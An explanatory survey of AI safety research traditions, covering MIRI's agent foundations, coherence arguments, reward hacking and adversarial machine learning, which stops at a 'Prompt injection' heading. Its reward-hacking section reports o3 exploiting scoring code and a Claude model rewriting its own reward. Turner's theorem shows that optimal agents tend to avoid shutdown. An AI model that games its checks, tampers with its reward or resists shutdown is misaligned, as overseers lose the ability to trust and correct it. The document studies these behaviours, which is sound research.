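AIXI observes the world from outside and acts on it through a fixed channel, whereas a real machine is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explained the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold even one complete hypothesis about it. Her own next action is also one of the facts she has to reason about.

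The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 note would bring more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof does exist, and an agent that searches for long enough will find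 it and take the $5.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar difficulty. To evaluate an action, such an agent calculates the probability of each result given the action, which means dividing by the probability that it will take the action. If it is already certain it won't take the action, it has to divide by zero.

Self-reference also makes it hard for a machine to trust its successors. A machine that builds something smarter than itself cannot predict everything the new machine will do, or the new machine would not be smarter. It therefore has to argue in general terms that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor's is too, because the successor reasons the same way. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on formal proof cannot complete the argument. MIRI called this the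 Löbian obstacle.

### Logical uncertainty

Standard probability theory doesn't account for the time it takes to think. Someone may know exactly how a complicated contraption moves a ball and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. The theory treats that person as if they had already worked out the answer.

Nobody has calculated the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so the sensible probability that it is 5 is about 1 in 10, but the theory does not permit that answer. The definition of pi determines the digit, and the reasoner is certain of that definition. A coherent reasoner must be at least as confident of a consequence as of whatever implies it, so it must assign the claim a probability of 1 if the digit is 5 and 0 if it is not.

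One way to avoid this problem is to treat a claim and its negation as unrelated labels. Soares (2016) accepted this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, but replied that the resulting probabilities would be useless for reasoning about logic. MIRI needed rules weaker than full coherence but strong enough to be useful, and it had two partial methods. One respected logical relationships, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so given enough digits of pi, it assigned the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to it being 3. The simplest versions of these methods were incompatible.

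Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, does both. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim proves true, and the reasoner must set its prices so that no computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is 5" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could sell it a share every time, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and gain an average of 20 cents a share without end. To prevent this, the prices must settle near 10 cents. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the prices can be badly wrong at any given time, and the method is far too slow to use in practice.

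### The Open Philanthropy review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was considering a grant to MIRI and asked four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess MIRI's recent work. Soares, who ran MIRI, published replies to their reviews of three papers. Two of the papers presented the partial methods for logical uncertainty, and the third concerned self-reference in a theorem-proving program.

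The reviews were lukewarm. One outside expert was enthusiastic about the general area and thought the researchers were smart, but also thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another thought the paper on patterns added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly everything in that review. A third found gaps in one of the paper's main proofs, and MIRI posted clarifications. Soares had emailed his predictions to Open Philanthropy beforehand. He gave the paper an 8% chance of a "good" from an outside reviewer and correctly expected complaints that it ignored standard simplifications. But he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, and the reviewer who found the gaps said that nobody could establish its validity as it stood.

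His replies are unusually frank about how MIRI chose its problems. He did not expect practical AI to be based on logic, but wrote that MIRI used it "mainly because there already exists a large body of theory and machinery" for handling logical sentences. This fits Kaplan's description of a scientist stating a problem in the form that available techniques can handle. The Löbian obstacle may be a by-product of using logic. One adviser thought it would probably not affect a machine that judged its own reliability from ordinary evidence, as people do. Soares mostly agreed, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time, but he thought that some paradoxes of self-reference would also affect machines that do not use logic.

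Soares also wrote that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that "aren't a natural fit for established methods and subfields" of computer science. It hoped that some deep problems were not especially hard and that researchers had neglected them because the usual methods did not suit them. When an adviser recommended work on a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how well it will do, Soares replied that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do that work. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which researchers tend towards problems their methods can handle. But a problem can suit a logician without suiting a computer scientist, and MIRI hired people for their ability in mathematics as well as computer science.

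Soares was defending his organisation to a funder, so his account warrants some caution. His remarks about neglected questions are believable because the 2014 agenda had already used the same criterion, and his remarks about logic are believable because they didn't help MIRI's case. Together they suggest that MIRI's toolkit affected how it stated its problems more than which subjects it thought important.

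In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms to prevent or explain a fault in a working AI system. Few AI researchers had taken up the work, and he found training machines to reason from human examples and feedback more promising. He was wary of relying too much on the lack of interest, because most philosophers had also ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a real advance. He still wanted the research to continue at about its existing size, since hardly anyone else would do it.

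Dewey has been right so far about what kind of system would come first. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned mostly from human writing and feedback. He and MIRI disagreed most about whether anyone can make such systems safe without the theory MIRI wanted, and the arrival of these systems doesn't settle that question.

### Must a capable agent maximise utility?

If advanced AI comes from training and not from MIRI's designs, it is less obvious why anyone should study ideal agents. The usual answer was that any sufficiently capable agent would end up behaving like one. The argument runs as follows:

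1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument usually add that such an agent will seek resources and resist being switched off. A simple case shows the argument's appeal. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. After three trades it has the fruit it started with and is three cents poorer. A trader can repeat this indefinitely, so philosophers call it a money pump.

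The best-known theorem behind the argument dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Independence means its preference between two options stays the same if both carry the same chance of yielding a third option instead. Continuity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it considers some gamble between A and C better than B and another worse.

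In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejects the first premise. He checked the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found that none supports the premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that inconsistent betting odds lead to guaranteed losses, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

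Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A money pump can exploit gaps too. An agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and may swap them for the album because it prefers neither. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, which leaves it a dollar poorer. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It would then keep the album, which doesn't go against its preferences because it never preferred the egg alone. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, provided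 its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer. The agent does have to remember what it has turned down, and because that history determines whether it will swap the album for the egg, no single ranking describes its choices.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four conditions in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). According to Thornley, however, his arguments for the other three conditions all assume completeness, so they fail if completeness fails.

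One critic answered with a small theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every move between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences cannot be circular. The critic acknowledged that pricing every move assumes completeness, and Thornley replied that ruling out circular preferences is not enough to produce a utility function. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* complained that, by the same standard, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because Arrow's theorem has assumptions too. The complaint has some force against Thornley's title, but the writers he quotes rarely mentioned completeness, and their conclusion doesn't follow without it. He and his first critic agreed on the most important point, that coherence alone cannot show AI to be dangerous. Someone also has to explain why an AI would have goals in the first place, and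 the critic thought there were plausible explanations.

Doubts about completeness are as old as utility theory. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who found it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) recounts. Decision theorists were therefore aware of the problem, but writers on AI safety adopted the theorem without von Neumann and Morgenstern's reservations.

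Tan, Carroll (not the economist who studied linear contracts) and colleagues write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that even if the argument worked, it would predict very little, because some utility function fits almost any behaviour, even that of an agent that does nothing. For many utility functions, finding choices that satisfy the axioms also takes an impractical amount of computing, so a sensible agent might not try.

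Tan and colleagues suggest that preferential gaps could make AI safer. An assistant that earns a reward on each task and prefers a higher total has a reason to talk its user into giving it easier tasks. It would have no such reason if it ranked outcomes only within a given series of tasks and had no preference between one series and another. They admit that it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

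### Testing language models for coherent preferences

By 2025 researchers could put the question to real systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. In their formula, every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability:

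P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The fit improved as the models got larger. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

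Because the test allows only "A" or "B" as answers, a model cannot say that it has no preference, and this limitation matters for Thornley's argument. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an agent with a preferential gap can also answer decisively if it breaks ties by an arbitrary habit. A better test would add a dollar to one option and check whether the choice changed.

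A consistent ranking can also have no influence on anything else. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had such rankings, using fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. If the rankings were goals, the models should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the models to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences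 altogether.

Actions may give better evidence of a model's preferences than answers on a questionnaire. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These results fit Mazeika's better than Zhou and Ackerman's. All three sets of results can be right if a model's preferences affect which task it picks but not how well it does the task.

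Coherence also depends on the subject and the wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports on five models, each given twelve sets of moral dilemmas. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of answers, but only 8 passed a stricter test, which required choices to follow the ranking at least nine times in ten. No model passed even the looser test on all twelve sets. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews argues for using theorems from decision theory to test and train AI systems. He cites an earlier experiment in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices much less consistent.

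*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) directly tests whether models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. According to Andrews, violations were widespread but became less common when models reasoned for longer. For continuity and independence, though, the experimenters told the models to act as money-maximisers, so the scores on those two conditions measure how well a model can follow the theory on request and reveal little about what it prefers without that instruction.

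The experiments give the coherence argument partial support. More capable models often have more consistent preferences, as the argument's proponents expected, but so far there is little evidence that a model pursues its fitted utility function across situations. Andrews adds that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals.

### The written goal

MIRI's approach assumed an agent with a goal written somewhere in its design. Its researchers did not think goals were easy to write, and the 2014 agenda has sections on specifying values and on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. But the diamond-maker's goal is still a line in its program, and the open question is what that line should contain. A trained network has no such line, since developers reward its behaviour and whatever goals it has result from the training. Dewey came close to stating this objection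 in 2017, when he doubted that MIRI's concepts would describe the first advanced systems well. MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant also saw part of the problem. They warn that a powerful enough search for good solutions can produce agents with aims of their own, which is known as learned optimisation.

Demski and Garrabrant presented their questions as intellectual puzzles and denied expecting future AI to be written in formal logic. In 2025 and 2026 other researchers were using parts of the agenda for more practical purposes. Andrews proposes training language models to avoid inconsistent probabilities by penalising them for any profit a bettor could be sure of making from them. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, a bettor who stakes 50 cents against each gains 10 cents whatever the weather. Andrews points out that logical induction rests on the same principle. *Why AI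 Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses incomplete preferences, which the coherence argument had ruled out, to design an agent that people can switch off. MIRI set out in 2014 to explain what good reasoning is for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about, and neither project attempts this.

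## Reinforcement learning researchers: faulty rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers also start from a written goal, the reward function. Unlike MIRI, they then train an agent on it and watch what the agent does.

Reinforcement learning researchers' standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest total reward. Most versions discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

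### The 2016 list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used this setting to make AI accidents a subject for experiments. Its six writers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They thought that talk of superintelligence easily became speculative, so they listed five problems that researchers could already study in ordinary systems. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

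| Problem | Where it arises in the setting | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward ignores most features of the state | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | Some unintended behaviour earns a high reward | Cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it |
| Scalable oversight | The true reward costs too much to check at every step | Throw away a phone because it can rarely ask whose it is |
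| Safe exploration | Learning means trying actions with unknown results | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The states in use differ from those in training | Clean an office with harsh chemicals that suited a factory |

Researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration and distributional shift, which concern how an agent learns once it has a reward, but much less about side effects and reward hacking, where the reward itself is wrong. A field that takes the reward as given would probably have this gap. Amodei and colleagues suggested another reason: an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. Earlier researchers may therefore have seen few cases of it.

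A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, turned several of the problems into small computer games. The agent sees one reward, while the researchers also score it on a hidden measure of what they really want. Two standard algorithms learned to earn the visible reward quite well but failed where the two measures differed. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle a wrong reward.

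### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players get points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

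By 2020 researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 such cases. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. A designer can avoid this fault by also taking away reward when the agent loses progress. If the boat earned a point for every metre forward along the course and lost one for every metre back, it would earn nothing for going in a full circle.

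Other cases had different causes. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it based on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the object. Amodei and colleagues mention an older example, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

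Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether this counts as a failure depends on what the researcher wants. Someone who tests a learning algorithm on Atari games wants to know whether it can raise the score, so finding a loophole is a good sign. It is a problem only for someone who wants the blocks stacked. This may partly explain why the field was slow to study faulty rewards, since many of them counted as successes on its usual tests. Better algorithms also make the problem worse, because they are more likely to find the loophole.

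### What the setting takes as given

In a Markov decision process, the reward comes from outside the agent, and the boundary between agent and world is fixed. Amodei and colleagues knew that neither assumption is literally true. As MIRI had argued about AIXI, an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with whatever computes its reward. Krakovna and colleagues extended this argument to people's preferences. A traffic system could satisfy its users, and earn a high reward, either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

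Tampering was not a new idea, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that most earlier work on it was theoretical. Still, the reinforcement learning researchers questioned these two assumptions of their own setting.

Reinforcement learning researchers paid less attention to the assumption of a single designer. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a human designer had some objective in mind and the system did something harmful instead. They discuss harm to other people, using the economists' term "negative externalities", but they treat it as something for the agent to learn to avoid and do not ask who should choose the objective.

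Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the list with real failures. (Their references stop at 2020, so they probably wrote the paper some years before posting it.) In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator in the car was looking at a phone. Uber had a mechanism for supervising operators, but managers, who could check on their behaviour afterwards, "rarely did so". The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

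In May 2016, a month before the list appeared, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system, so it had what researchers call safe interruptibility, but he had come to rely on it too much to react. Raji and Dobbe note that this problem with autopilots was well studied, citing research from 1997. People who study how humans use machines had described the missing factor, overreliance, almost twenty years earlier, without special access to AI systems.

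Their third case is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a new drug after results in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Amodei and colleagues would class this as a problem of scalable oversight and look for a better substitute for the true objective. Raji and Dobbe add the option of not using machine learning for the task.

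Amodei and colleagues could reply that they never meant to cover everything. They named privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy as separate subjects, strongly supported work on them, and warned that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing. Some of Raji and Dobbe's other examples, such as poorly paid data labellers, are known harms of building AI, not accidents. Uber's software also failed in a way that looks like ordinary distributional shift.

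The reply works less well for the crashes themselves. Both were accidents by Amodei and colleagues' definition, but their list has no category for a manager who does not check or a driver who stops paying attention. Better software or better management might have prevented either crash, but a researcher who works only with states, actions and rewards will tend to consider the software.

Roel Dobbe's training fits the hypothesis. He studied systems and control before his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he returned to the subject from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of whole organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, takes the same approach. It recommends senior safety staff, self-criticism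 after near misses and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. It also argues that safety needs constant management and repair rather than a one-time solution.

### Turner's theorem

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, used the setting to prove a well-known result and later decided that its vocabulary had misled him. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether a highly intelligent agent would seek power whatever its goal, or whether people who expect this are projecting human instincts onto machines. They defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measured it by averaging over possible reward functions:

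POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the highest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

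The theorem is about which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose a robot can turn left and be shut down for good, or turn right and settle in either the kitchen or the garden. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. The rewards 9, 5 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to turn right. Any three different numbers give the same count.

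Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the long-run options after one choice include a copy of those after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Because shutdown is a single state with no way out, most reward functions favour avoiding it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the related result about power for an observer who is unsure what the agent wants. Whatever probabilities the observer assigns to the possible goals, the state with more options has more power under most rearrangements of those probabilities.

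The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state and follows an optimal policy, and options that are exact copies of one another. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers do not choose rewards at random. If the robot's designer deliberately gives shutdown the 9, the robot turns left. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and gave an example in which the action that gains more power is best only a third of the time. They also wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

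Turner soon tried to drop some of these assumptions. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from advanced AI. His follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, does not require the agent to be optimal. It shows that decision-makers tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes.

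### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In 2022 Turner made a more basic objection, that reward shapes a trained agent but does not automatically become its aim. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the algorithms most associated with training chatbots on human feedback. In the simplest of them, the algorithm adjusts the network after each attempt like this:

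change in the network = learning rate × total reward × direction that makes the chosen actions more likely

Reward appears here only as a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or have it as a goal. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Turner compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

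Turner wrote that he had completed his doctorate in the subject while still believing that agents tried to maximise reward. A later version of the theorem paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, states in a footnote that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, the assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others.

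In another essay Turner blamed the field's vocabulary. He argued that "reward" suggests something the agent finds attractive, and "agent" suggests a will. He also objected to "optimal" and "power-seeking", both from the title of his own theorem, and advised researchers to replace such words at least in their private thinking. In a comment under the essay he estimated that misleading terms had probably wasted about 3,000 hours of his time, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

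Some readers thought Turner was blaming the words for bad arguments. One said that he used "expectation" to mean a weighted average without being confused by it, and that critics should look for a faulty step in the reasoning. Another said that a well-known argument for AI risk still holds if "reward" is replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". This is a fair test, and an argument that passes it does not depend on the word. But Turner's account of his own doctorate is some evidence that the vocabulary can mislead even a specialist.

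Other critics said that Turner's claim about reward holds only for the algorithms he had chosen. Model-based agents predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches for the moves that lead to the best expected outcome, so it plans towards its reward. One critic noted that Bostrom, whom Turner had accused of a mistake, was describing systems that learn to evaluate states, rather than policy-gradient methods. The critic also cited DreamerV3, a more recent agent that learns a model of its environment, as a step towards maximising reward directly. Turner, who had already agreed that AIXI would maximise its reward, replied that planning of this kind had not worked at scale, and that AlphaZero still plays extremely well without its search.

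Much of the disagreement goes away if, as another reader suggested, one separates the target of the training algorithm from that of the policy it produces. The algorithm is designed to raise reward, but the policy may aim at something else. The textbook description is accurate for a program that searches for reward as it runs, but finding out whether it fits a language model takes experiments.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

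In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, and in under 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could read the scoring code on the research tasks. In one task, the model was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that.

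Turner says such results do not contradict his argument, because "reward hacking" covers two different things. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended way to do well on the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers. In reward optimisation, the system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. He thinks almost all the reward hacking researchers have seen is specification gaming.

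Anthropic had tested for the rarer kind, tampering. Its researchers gradually nudged a Claude model towards changing its own reward function and then gave it the opportunity. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The low figure supports him, though at that rate a company that runs a model millions of times a day would still see it often. The experiment also leaves out systems that pursue reward without tampering, and nobody has a reliable way to detect those. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning may be pursuing the reward, or may only be using a common phrase for doing well.

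Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. It now occurs in the most capable language models on realistic programming work, which fits the prediction well. They also described the mechanism, using the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on the messes it can see, which are only some of the messes in the office. Similarly, a set of tests checks only part of what a program should do, so a model can pass them without writing a program that works.

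They were less accurate about which kind would matter first. They considered tampering with the reward particularly worrying, but so far it has been much rarer than gaming the task. They also wrote about agents that learn mainly by acting and collecting reward, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before it receives any reward. Turner also overlooked this when he argued that an agent would not think about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce such thoughts. He has since withdrawn that argument. He now thinks a system that pursues reward for its own sake is more likely than he thought in 2022, partly because a model may learn from its training text that clever AIs behave that way. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce such a system unprompted. He says he would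 be proved wrong by one that tries to influence its reward signal and, in more than 70% of clear choices, takes the reward over completing the task.

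## Security engineers: attackers and worst cases

Most of the reward hacks in the previous section surprised the people who designed the rewards. Security engineers expect such failures because they assume that somebody is looking for faults and will exploit them.

### Threat models

A threat model makes that assumption precise enough to test. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, divides a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change its inputs. A spammer, for example, wants a message to reach people's inboxes, may know roughly how the filter works, and can write anything that still advertises the product. For a worst-case test, engineers assume that the attacker knows everything about the filter, including its exact settings, so the safety of a filter that passes doesn't depend on secrecy.

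Machine learning researchers usually report average scores, which are a good guide if future cases resemble the test cases, but an attacker deliberately picks cases that don't. Suppose a filter lets through one spam message in a thousand. A spammer who finds that message can send it to a million people, and the filter will fail every time. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend measuring accuracy under attacks of increasing strength, because a system that is more accurate than another in ordinary use may be less accurate under attack.

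### Two discoveries of the same weakness

Researchers working on spam filters faced real attackers early on. In 2004 and soon afterwards, two groups showed that a few wording changes could get a spam email past a linear classifier, which adds up a score for each word, while keeping the message readable. Biggio and Roli count these as the first adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model go wrong) against such filters. By 2007 a leading machine learning conference was hosting a workshop on the subject.

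These researchers had a blind spot too. After almost a decade of studying attackers, people in the field still overestimated a defence because they had tested it with a weak attack. Many had come to believe that nonlinear classifiers, which combine features in more complicated ways, would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They credited the detector's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and it worked. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors like their own were vulnerable.

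Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on deep networks for recognising images, found the same weakness independently and published it in 2014. They had no attacker in mind and wanted to understand what a network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its answer. They expected to have to change the background or the object's shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The result drew wide attention, and many later papers treated 2014 as the beginning of the field. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers then rediscovered several already published methods.

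Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history, since some of the neglected work was theirs. But the publication dates are easy to check, and Ian Goodfellow, a prominent deep learning researcher, gives the same account of the two starting points in a talk they cite.

The spam researchers assumed an attacker but underestimated how widespread the weakness was. The deep learning researchers gave a striking demonstration of it, but because they weren't considering an attacker, they measured the smallest change that fools a network. That is a good measure of how sensitive the network is, but an attacker has no reason to stop there and will usually prefer a larger change that makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

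This comparison is close to the best test of the hypothesis, because two groups studied the same phenomenon in the same years with similar access to the systems. Both noticed it, so their methods affected how they described the problem more than whether they saw it. Disciplinary training may not fully explain the difference. Biggio and Roli work in an electrical engineering department, and they came to consider attackers because they chose to work on spam and malware.

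### Attacks without realistic attackers

By 2018 machine learning researchers had published dozens of defences against adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what these defences would protect. Well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker is given a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for instance, has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with obvious changes to the picture.

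The most common example in the papers was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car needs to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow signs down.

They also objected to how the papers measured robustness. The usual measure is roughly:

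error under attack = average over test examples of (1 if a permitted change fools the model, otherwise 0)

Robust accuracy accounts for the worst permitted change to each example, but it is still an average over the examples. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 photographs of stop signs correctly under every permitted change. It scores 95%, but an attacker who can choose which photograph to alter will choose one of the other five.

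Even this average is hard to calculate, because finding the worst change is usually impractical. Researchers search for a bad change instead, and a poor search makes the model look safer than it is. Later tests showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Some papers reported that a model held up better against a stronger attacker, which makes no sense, because a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can.

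Machine learning researchers had borrowed the idea of an attack without the threat model that gives it a purpose. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there were other reasons to study small changes to inputs, such as learning how networks generalise. Goodfellow was a co-author and most of the group worked at Google Brain, so much of this criticism came from within machine learning.

### Prompt injection

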